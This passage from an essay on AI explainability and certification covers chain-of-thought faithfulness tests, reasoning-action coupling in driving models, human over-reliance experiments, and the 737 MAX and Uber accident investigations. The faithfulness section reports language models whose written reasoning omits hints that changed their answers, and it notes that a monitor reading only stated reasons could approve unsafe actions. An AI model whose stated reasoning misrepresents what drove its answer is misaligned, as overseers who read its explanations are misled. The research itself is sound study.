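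People who work on certification seem to have reached a similar view from experience. Fresz, Göbels and colleagues (2024), in *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI*, interviewed 15 experts on explanation methods and certification. The experts said that explanations had helped them find errors and biases in models, but they expected explanations to provide little assurance, because certification needs comprehensive and correct information. They still commonly used SHAP, despite knowing of the criticisms, because it is free and easy to run.

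### Reasons in words

Heat maps are ambiguous even when they are faithful. A bright patch over the runway doesn't show whether the network responded to the runway's shape or its texture. A written explanation could state which, and many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. The usual way to test whether this reasoning is faithful is to add a hint to the prompt that changes the model's answer, then check whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

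In 2025, Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested whether language models' explanations mention hints given with multiple-choice questions. They used six kinds of hint, such as a remark that an expert favours one answer, and counted only the cases in which the hint had influenced the answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

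Young repeated the test on 12 models with publicly available weights, including several released in late 2025 and early 2026. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each of six hints pointing to a wrong answer. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. Acknowledgment of the hint in the reasoning ranged from 39.7% of these cases for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models did not clearly acknowledge hints more often. Models acknowledged a leaked answer key in 79% of cases, but when the hint claimed they had given the same answer before, they acknowledged it in only 36%.

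DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this study, nearly double the figure from Chen and colleagues. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, the model may have changed, and the judge, another AI model, accepted looser acknowledgements. A different judging procedure raised the average for the same transcripts from 69.7% to 82.6%, and the figure for one model from 68.3% to 98.9%. Nobody labelled a sample by hand to check which procedure was right. An applicant could hardly use such a percentage in an assurance case when it depends so heavily on the judge.

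It also matters which text people see. In the companion paper *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) searched for hint-related keywords separately in the models' reasoning and in the final answers shown to users. In 55.4% of 10,506 cases the keywords appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer, and in 11.8% they appeared in neither. One model's final answers contained none of the keywords in any of 819 cases. Keyword searches are crude, since "source" or "pattern" can appear by chance and the search can miss paraphrases. But a driver or pilot would have time to read only the final answer, where most of the omissions occurred.

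The researchers in these experiments knew what to look for because they had planted the hint. A developer who doesn't suspect that a landing network relies on a row of hangars would not think to check whether its reasoning mentions them.

### Driving models that give reasons

Nvidia's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) is a driving model that takes in camera images and the car's recent motion, writes a short account of what it sees and what it will do, then generates a path for about the next six seconds. The developers trained it on examples that link each driving decision to its cause in the scene, then used reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs, to improve the reasoning and make the path agree with it. Nvidia reports that the reinforcement learning stage improved agreement between reasoning and path by 37%, and the quality of the reasoning, as graded by another AI model, by 45%. It also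 reports that in simulation the car left the road 35% less often than with a version that only plans paths. This last result bears directly on safety, but it comes from measuring the car's driving rather than from reading the model's explanations.

A model's stated reason can agree with its planned path even if neither depends on the other, because both come from the same images. If a pedestrian is in view, the model might generate the reason "slowing for a pedestrian" and, separately, plan a path on which the vehicle slows down.

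Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested for dependence by interfering with the reasons. They took four driving models, including Alpamayo-R1 and its successor Alpamayo-1.5, and fed each one an altered version of its own reasoning while keeping the images the same. A decision to stop for a pedestrian might become a statement that the way ahead is clear. Any change of wording can disturb the path slightly, so they subtracted the effect of a harmless paraphrase:

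effect of meaning = change in path after the edit − change in path after a paraphrase

The effect was small compared with the change in path when Manalu and colleagues blanked the cameras. They also erased the object named in the reasoning, such as a stopped truck, from the images and ran the models again to see whether the reason and the path changed together. They conclude from the two experiments that the reasoning is only weakly coupled to the driving.

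Blanking every camera is a drastic change, so an effect that looks small by comparison could still matter on a narrow road. Manalu and colleagues also say their copy of Alpamayo-R1 lacked the reinforcement-learning stage, so their result for that model does not test Nvidia's 37% claim. But Alpamayo-1.5 did have such training, and *CausalDriveBench* (2026) found that the model's reasoning had no measurable influence on its path. Given the same scene with inserted reasons for emergency braking, turning or hard acceleration, the model produced nearly identical paths, as long as it had either the images or the car's recent motion.

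Weak coupling between a car's written reasoning and its driving is not necessarily dangerous. A car that is given a false sentence saying the road is clear, and still brakes for a pedestrian, is driving well, though the sentence is no longer useful as evidence about the car. Nvidia suggests that written reasoning could allow safety checks while the car is moving, but a runtime monitor that read only the reasons might approve a dangerous path because the reasons were sensible.

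Developers can train a model to connect its stated reasoning more strongly to its steering. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) describes rewarding a model when its own reasoning makes it more confident in its chosen path than it would be with no reasoning or with reasoning for a different manoeuvre. These rewards do not compare the path with the correct one, so a model could earn them even if it misread a lane marking and followed its reasoning into the wrong lane. A stronger connection would make the stated reasons more informative, but it would also let mistakes in them affect the steering.

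### Models that people can read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that developers should use models people can read directly for high-stakes decisions, instead of explaining black boxes. *Interpretability evaluation*, Ward's guidance from a University of York programme on autonomous systems, quotes her objection that post-hoc explanations are "not faithful to what the original model computes". If a readable explanation matched a runway-detection network on every image, it could replace the network.

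Suppose a readable landing system accepts a runway if 0.6 × markings + 0.4 × edges is at least 0.5. It will reject every runway whose markings are under snow, since the edges contribute at most 0.4. An authority could discover this from the formula before the first flight, without heat maps. Because the formula applies to every input, it is close to a design explanation.

Such a model can still be wrong. For example, the same formula accepts a motorway with bright lane markings, which score 0.6 even if the edges are invisible. A reviewer could work this out from the formula, but only if they thought to consider motorways. The formula also does not show how often snow falls on the airports in the operational design domain or how accurately the system measures the markings, so the authority would need weather records and tests.

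Camera images also make the markings difficult to measure. An image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels contains a million brightness values, and none of them means anything alone, because a pixel that shows tarmac in one frame may show grass in the next. A weighted sum of all the pixels would be faithful by construction, but nobody could understand a million weights, and the sum would be poor at finding a runway that moves around the image. The system must first turn the pixels into edges and markings. If it uses a neural network for this, the readable formula takes its inputs from a component that nobody can read.

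Some researchers are trying to make the network itself easier to interpret. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) presents an image classifier designed to show how much each patch of the image contributes to its answer. Its heat maps changed greatly when the researchers randomised its weights, as faithful heat maps should. *Sum-of-Parts* proposes networks that attribute their outputs to groups of features. An engineer could learn from such a network that a patch of runway counted heavily, but not necessarily what the network had detected in the patch.

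Rudin also calls it a "myth" that readable models must be less accurate. She may be right about decisions based on a dozen well-chosen measurements, such as whether to grant a loan, but an accurate readable model may not exist for finding a runway in haze from several kilometres away. Someone would have to build one and compare its errors with the network's. If the errors were similar, an authority would have good reason to prefer the readable model, because engineers could trace each mistake to a rule and correct it.

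## Experiments on people who supervise with explanations

Even if engineers could read every step of a landing system, its pilot would still have to notice when it was wrong. Many researchers expected explanations to help with this, but several experiments found that explanations make people more willing to follow advice whether it is right or wrong. Most experiments on this question use volunteers doing simple tasks on a screen.

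### Scoring right and wrong advice separately

In the standard experiment, researchers assign people at random to decide alone, with a system's advice, or with the advice and an explanation. They know the correct answers and choose the cases so that the system is wrong on a known share of them. They score each group separately on the cases where the system is right and the cases where it is wrong. This lets them measure *under-reliance*, which means rejecting correct advice, as well as over-reliance. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026) describes how a drone pilot who ignores a valid warning of radio jamming may lose the drone, while one who believes a false warning abandons the mission unnecessarily.

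A single accuracy score can hide over-reliance. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, asked 199 people online to look at photographs of meals, pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and replace it with something similar in flavour but lower in carbohydrate. A simulated AI gave advice that was wrong for a quarter of the meals. Its display listed the ingredients it had recognised, suggested four replacements, and estimated how much each would reduce the carbohydrate and how similar it would taste.

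The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to remove. The last column covers designs that pushed people to think for themselves, for example by asking for their own answer first. The bottom row is calculated from the two rows above it.

| Meals | People alone | Advice with an explanation | Explained advice, with a push to think |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
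| System wrong (a quarter of meals) | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| System right (three-quarters of meals) | about 40% | about 72% | about 67% |

Explained advice raised overall accuracy by 14 points. Accuracy rose by about 32 points on the three-quarters of meals the system got right and fell by 41 points on the rest. On these figures, explained advice would raise overall accuracy unless the system was wrong on more than about 44% of meals. Hardly anyone would install a system with that error rate, so a trial that reported only overall accuracy would almost always favour explained advice.

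When the advice was wrong, people followed it 64% of the time and made some other mistake 27% of the time. The simulated AI's error was failing to recognise the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, so someone who compared the list of ingredients with the photograph might have seen rice on the plate but not on the list. Buçinca and colleagues think people rarely analyse each explanation and instead form a general idea of how competent the system is, then follow or ignore it accordingly.

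This experiment had no group that saw advice without an explanation. It therefore shows that explained advice can make people worse at catching errors, but not how much of that effect was due to the explanation.

### What explanations add to advice

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, included the missing comparison. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from an American law-school entrance test. They chose cases on which the system was about as accurate as people working alone, at 84% on the reviews and 65% on the logic questions. One group saw the system's answer and its confidence as a percentage. Other groups also saw an explanation. For reviews, this was either words highlighted by LIME or a passage chosen by one of the researchers.

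On the beer reviews, people alone scored 82% and the system 84%, while people who saw the system's answers and confidence scored 89%. Researchers call it *complementary performance* when the team does better than either alone. Adding LIME's highlights gave 88%, a difference that could easily be chance. On the other two tasks, explanations also brought no significant gain over confidence scores.

Although the totals did not change, explaining the recommended answer on the beer reviews and the logic questions made people more accurate when the system was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, explanations instead improved accuracy on the system's mistakes by 5%. Most people could spot those mistakes unaided, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that people may have learned to rely on the system less.

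Better explanations did not solve the problem. For the logic questions, the researchers adapted the explanations in a test-preparation book and wrote an equally polished argument for each wrong answer. A well-written argument can also persuade people of a wrong answer, so correcting the faults of heat maps may not be enough to make them helpful.

Bansal and colleagues also tried explanations that changed with the system's confidence. The display gave reasons only for the recommended answer when confidence was high, and added reasons for the alternative when it was low. People agreed less often with doubtful advice, but their accuracy did not improve significantly, perhaps because they still did not know which answer was right. A pilot who doubts the marked runway can climb away without knowing where the real one is, so the design might be more useful in a cockpit than in the experiment, provided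 that the landing system's confidence falls when it mistakenly marks a taxiway as the runway.

Earlier studies seemed more favourable to explanations, but they usually tested systems that were much better than people. In one study of fake hotel reviews that Bansal and colleagues cite, people alone scored 51%, the system 87%, and people with its help 75%. Under these conditions, an explanation can improve the score by leading people to agree with the system more often, even if they don't understand the explanation or catch any errors.

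### Averages over many experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a *meta-analysis* that combines the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Effect sizes are in Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Neither explanations nor confidence scores from the system made a significant difference.

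Whether people or the AI were better at the task mattered much more. The combination beat both when people were better (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Two tasks in the same study illustrate this. In identifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the combination 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the combination 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves.

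If that is right, a pilot supervises the landing system best in clear weather, when the pilot could land without it. The pilot is least able to judge the system's guidance in fog, when it is needed most. However, the experiments varied widely, and none of the averages comes from experiments on landing aircraft.

In a successor study, *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier review. As before, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). Unlike in the earlier review, gains over people alone were larger in experiments where the AI gave an explanation.

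That finding is weak evidence that explanations help people catch errors. Gains over people alone were also larger when the AI outperformed the people, so some of the benefit may come from people following the AI more often, as in the hotel-review study. The meal experiment would also count as a gain on this measure, despite the fall from 49% to 8%. Vaccaro and colleagues call the comparison exploratory because experiments with explanations may differ in many ways from those without them. They checked the AI agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage.

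### When people bother to check

Averages can also hide conditions in which explanations work well. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, propose that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit. Many people will accept the advice without checking if checking the explanation takes as much effort as doing the task, but more will check when the task is hard and the explanation makes checking easy.

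They tested this in five experiments with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI recommended an exit and was right about 80% of the time. Some people also saw the AI's route highlighted on the screen. When the recommended exit was wrong, the highlighted route passed through a wall, so anyone who followed it carefully would find the mistake.

In small and medium mazes, the highlighted route had no clear effect on how often people accepted a wrong exit. In the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares), it reduced this over-reliance. Tracing one route through a maze that size takes much less searching than solving it. When the same route appeared as a list of words such as "left, up, right", it was much harder to check, and over-reliance was higher than with the highlight and no different from giving no explanation.

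People also accepted fewer wrong exits when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. Over-reliance is therefore partly a choice that designers and employers can influence. An airline could do so through training and procedures as well as the display.

In the most striking condition, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong exit. But only 15 people saw this version, each with three wrong exits. If we treat those 45 cases as independent, the 3/p rule shows only that the rate of over-reliance was below about 7%. The software could also mark the mistake because it had the locations of the walls, an advantage that a landing system lacks. If a developer could detect whenever the runway outline was wrong, it would be better to withhold the guidance than to turn the outline blue.

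Designers can also make people think before they accept advice. Buçinca and colleagues tested three designs in which, to see the advice, people had to give their own answer first, wait 30 seconds, or request it. Taken together, these designs raised the share of correct choices when the advice was wrong from 8% to 27%, still well below the 49% for people working alone. No one design was significantly better than the others.

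A landing crew could use the first method by identifying the runway on the camera image before the system marks it. The 30-second wait would be harder to fit in, because an airliner approaching at 140 knots flies more than a nautical mile and descends about 350 feet in that time. Thinking for oneself also seems to worsen performance when the advice is right, from about 72% to 67% in the table.

Such designs also help some people more than others. Buçinca and colleagues used a short questionnaire to identify people who enjoy demanding mental work. When the advice was wrong, the designs raised how often these people chose both the right ingredient and the best replacement from 2% to 11%. For the others, the rise was only from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. An average improvement would therefore not show that every pilot in an airline would benefit.

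### Explaining and checking are different jobs

Fok and Weld (*In Search of Verifiability*, 2023) argue that experiments disagree because explanations differ in how much effort it takes to check an answer with them. In their view, an explanation improves a team's decisions to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. A highlighted path through a maze does this, as does a quotation from a trusted source that contains the answer to a factual question. A list of the main factors behind a prediction that a prisoner will reoffend does not, because those factors cannot show what the prisoner will do.

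Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier experiments by whether the explanation let people check the AI's answer. In the five where it did, the person and the AI together did better than either alone. In 21 of the other 24, the team did not beat the better of the two. The remaining three teams did, but without clear help from the explanation. Two of those three results came from the tasks of Bansal and colleagues in which confidence scores alone had been enough to produce the improvement.

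The pattern is impressive, but Fok and Weld already knew the results when they decided which explanations allow checking. They also used some judgement about what counts as success. They include a trivia experiment by Feng and Boyd-Graber among the five successes, although both had been on the team of Bansal and colleagues, which earlier counted it among the studies where people working with the AI did not beat the AI alone. The experiments of Vasconcelos and colleagues are better support, because they deliberately varied the difficulty of checking and over-reliance changed mostly as predicted.

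On this account, faithfulness is "largely irrelevant" to the person making the decision. A path through a maze that reaches the exit without crossing a wall proves the answer correct, even if the AI found the exit another way and drew the path afterwards. A pilot cannot use a heat map to check the corners, however faithful the map is.

The best cockpit display might therefore explain very little. The system could draw its predicted runway outline over the camera image and show the runway number and the aircraft's position on a chart. A pilot could then see if the outline lay on a taxiway, or if the chart showed the aircraft to one side of the runway. The display would not reveal how the network found the corners, or an error of two pixels.

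Checking an explanation can also reveal an error without revealing the right answer. In a maze, a path that crosses a wall is wrong, but the exit it leads to may still be right, so someone still has to search for the correct exit. Similarly, a pilot who sees that an outline doesn't fit the tarmac knows the guidance is wrong but still has no safe line to follow.

If a person can easily check an answer, a program often can too. A few lines of code could test whether a path crosses a wall, without lapses in attention. A runtime monitor could compare the network's position estimate with GPS before the pilot saw either. The case for a checkable explanation in the cockpit is therefore strongest when the check needs human judgement, such as deciding whether vehicles are blocking the marked runway.

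Fok and Weld limit their claim to people making decisions about individual cases. They accept that faithful explanations may help engineers debug a system or predict how it will behave on new cases.

### Operators of drones, ships and air traffic

Researchers who study operators usually use the term *transparency* for any information that helps a person understand what an automated system is doing and why. Their findings are more favourable than those on quizzes and reviews. *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) cites literature reviews by van de Merwe and colleagues and by Bhaskara and colleagues, which found that transparency generally helps people and automation work together. It also cites a meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues, in which transparency greatly improved the team's accuracy, moderately improved its speed, and made people depend more on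 the automation.

Part of the difference may lie in what researchers count as transparency. Sargent and colleagues include the raw data behind the advice, which an operator can use to check the advice. A radar display that shows the distance between two aircraft is transparent in this sense and supports the kind of checking Fok and Weld have in mind, but a heat map on the same screen might not support that checking.

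Experiments with uncrewed vehicles show how advice can weaken that checking. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025), 142 students chose the better of two vehicles for each of 120 missions, with a minute for each decision. The right choice depended on travel time, fuel use, how easily an enemy could detect the vehicle, and obstacles such as traffic on its route. Some students saw bar graphs of an automated system's scores for each vehicle, and others also saw how the system had calculated them. In half of the missions, the system recommended a vehicle. It sometimes overlooked an obstacle or miscalculated its effect.

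Recommendations made the students faster and more accurate, but worse at telling whether the system's information was correct. The extra information also made decisions faster, reduced the students' sense of workload, and increased their trust, but it improved the accuracy of their choices only when it came with a recommendation. Removing recommendations to make people more alert may therefore lead them to make worse choices.

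Landing systems present the same choice. At EASA's Level 1A, the system would mark the runway, and at Level 1B it would recommend whether to continue the landing. If pilots behave like the students, the recommendation would help them with ordinary decisions but make them less likely to notice when the runway corners were marked incorrectly. An authority would need separate results for ordinary decisions and for noticing marking errors, because a missed error could cause a crash.

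Earlier experiments on similar tasks had mixed results when the advice was wrong. Gegoff and colleagues report that transparency usually helps people use automation more accurately, often without adding time or workload. But in some experiments it made people more inclined to agree, so they rejected wrong advice no more often than before, or even less often. *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, from the same university, reports that greater transparency improved accurate use by 0.43 standard deviations in its laboratory's previous studies. This improvement is useful to a designer, but the figure is an average over right and wrong advice.

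Pharmer and colleagues studied a task with more time pressure. In the first of two experiments, 72 psychology students steered a simulated ship to avoid a collision. A decision aid recommended a turn, and the students had eight seconds to choose a turn. In an earlier experiment with a similar aid, students had accepted 89% of its advice to turn right and pass behind the other ship, which is the preferred maneuver under the rules of navigation, but only 63% of its advice to turn left. Students who rejected the advice to turn left tended to pass much closer to the other ship.

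The researchers then changed the aid to account for the navigation rules and told students about this before they began. Students followed its advice more often and steered more safely than in an earlier experiment. Because the aid was different in that experiment, the improvement may have come from the explanation, better advice, or both. In the second experiment, half of the students also received a confidence estimate with the advice, but it brought no benefit.

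If the explanation did help, it helped before the task began. Pilots could get the same kind of explanation in a classroom, where they would have time to think about it. A trainer might tell them that the landing system gives priority to the runway selected in the flight computer, to help them understand a sudden change in the guidance.

These students had little training and nothing at stake beyond course credit or a small bonus. Professionals are harder to recruit, but some researchers have shown them explanations too. *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes a study in which controllers commented aloud while watching two AI agents direct simulated traffic. The display marked the aircraft that each agent treated as relevant to its decision. One controller noticed that an agent was treating a fast aircraft as a concern when it was gaining on a slower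 one by only 12 knots. At that rate, it would take 25 minutes to close a gap of five nautical miles.

The controllers knew enough to check what the display showed them, and they worked out that the agent was too cautious, which is useful to its developers. But they were commenting aloud and looking for mistakes, so the experiment cannot establish how often they would recognise one while also handling radio calls and other traffic. It is harder still to know whether they would notice that an agent had overlooked a real conflict, because the display would have nothing to mark.

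### What people say and what they do

Many of these experiments ask people how much they trust the system, but the answers can be misleading about how much they rely on it. Pharmer and colleagues found only low correlations between students' ratings of trust and how often they followed the aid. They cite a meta-analysis by Patton and Wickens with the same pattern, in which people who trusted automation more did not necessarily depend on it more. Changes in the automation's reliability affected ratings of trust more than twice as much as they affected behaviour.

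People can rate a system highly and still supervise it badly. In the meal experiment, people who trusted the system more, or said they would like to use it often, did worse on the meals it got wrong. Participants also rated the designs that made them think as more complex than the simple explanations. A developer who chose the cockpit display by pilots' preference might have picked the less safe version.

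Bansal and colleagues also found a gap between people's opinions of the system and the accuracy of their decisions. On the beer reviews, 57% of people who saw only the system's advice and confidence found its help useful, compared with 70% of those who also saw the researchers' explanations, which varied with the system's confidence. The second group's decisions were not significantly more accurate.

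Ratings can still show what helps people accept a system. Theis, Jentzsch and colleagues (2023), in *Requirements for Explainability and Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Collaborative Work*, reviewed research on what people need to accept AI, with air traffic controllers and pilots in mind. They found that users mainly want information about a system's results and behaviour, while developers want to know how it works internally. Information about a system's limits and possible failures can increase acceptance. An airline would want to know this, but it isn't evidence that pilots will catch the system's errors.

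In *Trust Considerations for Explainable Robots*, Sanneman and Shah (2020) recommend measuring both trust and behaviour, and comparing them with what the system can do. They also want people to know how the system's ability varies between situations. For example, a driver might rightly trust a car on the motorway but not in a city where it has had little training. An experiment on the landing system would have to measure pilots' reliance separately in clear air and in haze, because a single trust rating would not show how their reliance differed between the two.

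### Errors that almost never happen

The systems' error rates are a larger obstacle to using these results for certification. The table compares these rates with the landing system's, which in the earlier examples misleads the pilot on one approach in 10,000.

| Task | Cases each person judged | Wrong advice | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beer or book reviews (Bansal and colleagues) | 50 | 8 | 16% |
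| Logic questions (Bansal and colleagues) | 20 | 7 | 35% |
| Meals, in each half of the experiment (Buçinca and colleagues) | 12 | 3 | 25% |
| Small and medium mazes (Vasconcelos and colleagues) | 30 | 6 | 20% |
| Ship collisions that required a turn (Pharmer and colleagues) | 32 | 4 | 12.5% |
| One year of airline approaches | 500 | 0.05 on average | 0.01% |

Researchers need many errors in an experiment to measure how people respond to wrong advice. But people who see several mistakes within half an hour have good reason to stay alert.

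The theory that people weigh costs and benefits suggests that they would check less if errors were rarer. In the maze experiment with the 50-cent reward, the system was wrong one time in four, which made a perfect check worth about 12.5 cents. If the system were wrong one time in 10,000, the same check would be worth 0.005 cents. Pharmer and colleagues also report that people depend more on automation as it becomes more reliable, although the increase is smaller than the gain in reliability warrants.

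Pilots could be much better than online volunteers at catching errors because they have years of training, procedures that require certain checks, a second pilot beside them and their own lives at stake. The maze and meal experiments can't show how far these advantages would make up for the rarity of errors. Neither the 8% success rate from the nutrition quiz nor the perfect score from the maze with the blue path is therefore a valid input for calculating how often a pilot and a landing system fail together.

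The experiments are much better suited to comparing displays. Participants are randomly assigned to a version, so a difference between groups is probably due to the display. A developer could compare heat maps with runway outlines this way and discard whichever made pilots follow more wrong guidance. The results can also undermine an assumption in a safety argument. Given Bansal and colleagues' findings, an applicant cannot assume that pilots will catch more errors just because the system explains itself, and would have to test the actual display.

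Such a test could better match service conditions by giving each pilot only one error. Suppose 30 airline pilots each fly 50 simulated approaches with correct guidance, and then the system, without warning, marks a taxiway instead of the runway. At five minutes an approach, this would take about 130 hours in the simulator. If all 30 pilots caught the error, the 3/p rule would support the claim that pilots miss fewer than 1 in 10 errors of that kind. If one pilot missed it, the researchers would need about 47 pilots in total to support the same claim.

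Few pilots would expect the error, but they would still know they were in an experiment. Fifty approaches are also only about five weeks of an airline pilot's work. Evidence about how people behave after months or years of correct guidance has to come from real operations, where investigators have studied crews and drivers who failed to notice that something was wrong.

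## What accident investigations show

Investigators' reports on the Boeing 737 MAX and two automated cars show what the software computed, what the people at the controls could have known, and how much time they had to act on that information.

### Rules that engineers could read

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to push the nose up when the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, was high. Boeing countered this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which tilted the horizontal stabilizer at the tail. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents without assigning blame, reviewed how MCAS won approval. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process…* (2019) describes its rules, which fit on a card:

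1. Act only if the pilots are flying by hand, the flaps are fully retracted, and an angle-of-attack sensor reads above a threshold that depends on the aircraft's speed.
2. Tilt the stabilizer to bring the nose down.
3. When the reading falls below the threshold, move the stabilizer back.
4. Stop if the pilots use their own trim switches, which also move the stabilizer. If the reading is still high five seconds later, bring the nose down again.

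On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX took off from Jakarta with a left sensor that read 21 degrees too high. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by Indonesia's transport safety committee, the KNKT, lists 17 nose-down commands by MCAS between 06:25:27 and 06:29:38 local time. The recorded movements closely fit MCAS's rules, with most commands coming five seconds after the crew had finished trimming the nose back up. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, another faulty sensor set off MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX near Addis Ababa, and 157 people died.

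Nobody needed a heat map or any other post-hoc method to understand MCAS. An engineer could have worked out by hand the pattern of commands it would issue if a sensor were stuck at a high reading. But its rules contained nothing about how often sensors fail or what pilots do when one fails, and Boeing's safety case depended on both.

### The assumptions behind the approval

Boeing classified an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as a major failure. When it extended MCAS to lower speeds in 2016, pilots reassessed the hazard in a simulator and the classification stayed the same. A catastrophic classification would have required the permitted probability of such an activation to be 10,000 times lower. MCAS would also have been subject to the FAA's rule that no single failure may be catastrophic, and a single faulty sensor could activate it.

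Boeing based the classification on the assumption that pilots would notice the trim wheel turning, the nose dropping or the controls getting heavier, and would correct the trim immediately. If the movement continued, they would follow a memorised procedure for a runaway stabilizer, which includes switching off the electric trim. To test the hazard in the simulator, Boeing moved the stabilizer as MCAS would but did not simulate a faulty sensor, so the test pilots had only one problem to recognise. On the accident flights, the faulty sensor reading that activated MCAS also made the captain's control column shake to warn of a stall and made the two pilots' airspeed and altitude displays disagree.

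Three crews are known to have experienced the fault: the two that crashed and the crew that flew the Lion Air aircraft the night before it crashed. The NTSB found that none responded as Boeing had assumed. According to The Jakarta Post (2019), the KNKT told victims' families that the assumptions were "consistent with current industry guidelines" but turned out to be incorrect.

MCAS's readable rules made the flaw easy to find, which is a real advantage over a neural network, where nobody can work out from the weights what a stuck sensor will cause. But a reviewer still had to think of the stuck sensor, follow its effects through the rest of the cockpit, and doubt that the pilots would cope. Perfect knowledge of the code would not have supplied any of those steps. Boeing later redesigned MCAS. According to Flightradar24, the new version compares both sensors, activates only once in response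 to a false reading, and never moves the stabilizer further than the pilots can overcome with the control column.

### What the crews could know

Neither the flight manual nor the pilots' training mentioned MCAS. The KNKT concluded that the omission made the crews' task harder, which is good evidence that pilots need a design explanation of the systems they supervise, at least in outline. On the Lion Air flight, the first officer spent the critical minutes on a different problem, unreliable airspeed. At 06:24:31 he could not find the checklist for it. At 06:25:11 he said there wasn't one, and six seconds later he found it. He was still reading it, between calls from air traffic control, as MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down.

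The crew on the previous night had no better information about MCAS, but they noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself nose-down. The captain switched off the electric trim, tried it again, saw the problem return, and switched it off for the rest of the flight. They flew on to Jakarta with the manual trim wheel, without learning why the aircraft had trimmed itself nose-down.

The lack of an explanation caused harm after the crew landed. The captain reported that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed, but did not mention the shaking control column or the disabled trim. An alert for disagreement between the angle-of-attack sensors was not available on that aircraft, so the crew couldn't report that either. The KNKT says that only the maintenance tasks for that alert would have fixed the reported fault. The contributing factors quoted by the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives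 include gaps in the log that left both the mechanics and the next crew without information they needed.

The kind of explanation pilots receive matters. A faithful explanation of MCAS's decision would have been "nose down because the angle of attack is too high", which would have matched the stall warning and pointed the pilots towards a stall that was not happening. A message that the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, with an instruction to switch off the electric trim, would have been far more useful, although it would have explained the fault rather than the decision.

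In two of its seven recommendations, the NTSB similarly asked for diagnostic tools that show pilots the most urgent action when many alerts appear together. The other five concern how manufacturers and authorities check their assumptions about pilots' responses. The NTSB compared the accidents with the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009, when a series of failure messages did not help the crew to see that their airspeed probes were blocked. Even if each alert accurately reports a symptom, the crew still has to find the common cause.

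The Ethiopian crash shows that a crew can know which switch to use and still run out of time or strength. In November 2018, between the two crashes, the FAA ordered a change to the flight manual that described the effects of a false angle-of-attack reading and told pilots to leave the electric trim switched off. The Ethiopian crew discussed the trim switches, and the flight data suggest that they turned them off. But the stabilizer was still tilted nose-down, so they had to keep pulling on the control column. The data suggest that the electric trim was on again about half a minute before impact, and MCAS activated once more. An account on the aviation safety website SKYbrary, *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*, adds that the engines remained at takeoff thrust and that opposing MCAS eventually became impossible.

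### Six seconds in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated Volvo that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road outside a crosswalk. A safety driver was behind the wheel. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the software computed and where the driver was looking.

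The software used radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It assigned each object a class, such as vehicle, bicycle or "other", then predicted its path from that class and its earlier positions. Whenever the class changed, the software discarded those positions. A single position doesn't show which way an object is moving, so the software either treated a reclassified object as stationary or assigned it a typical goal for its class, such as following its lane. The software had no such goal for a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk.

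| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | Looking down |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | Looking down |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | Looking down |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane | Looking down |
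| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | Looking down |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Looks up at about 1 second |
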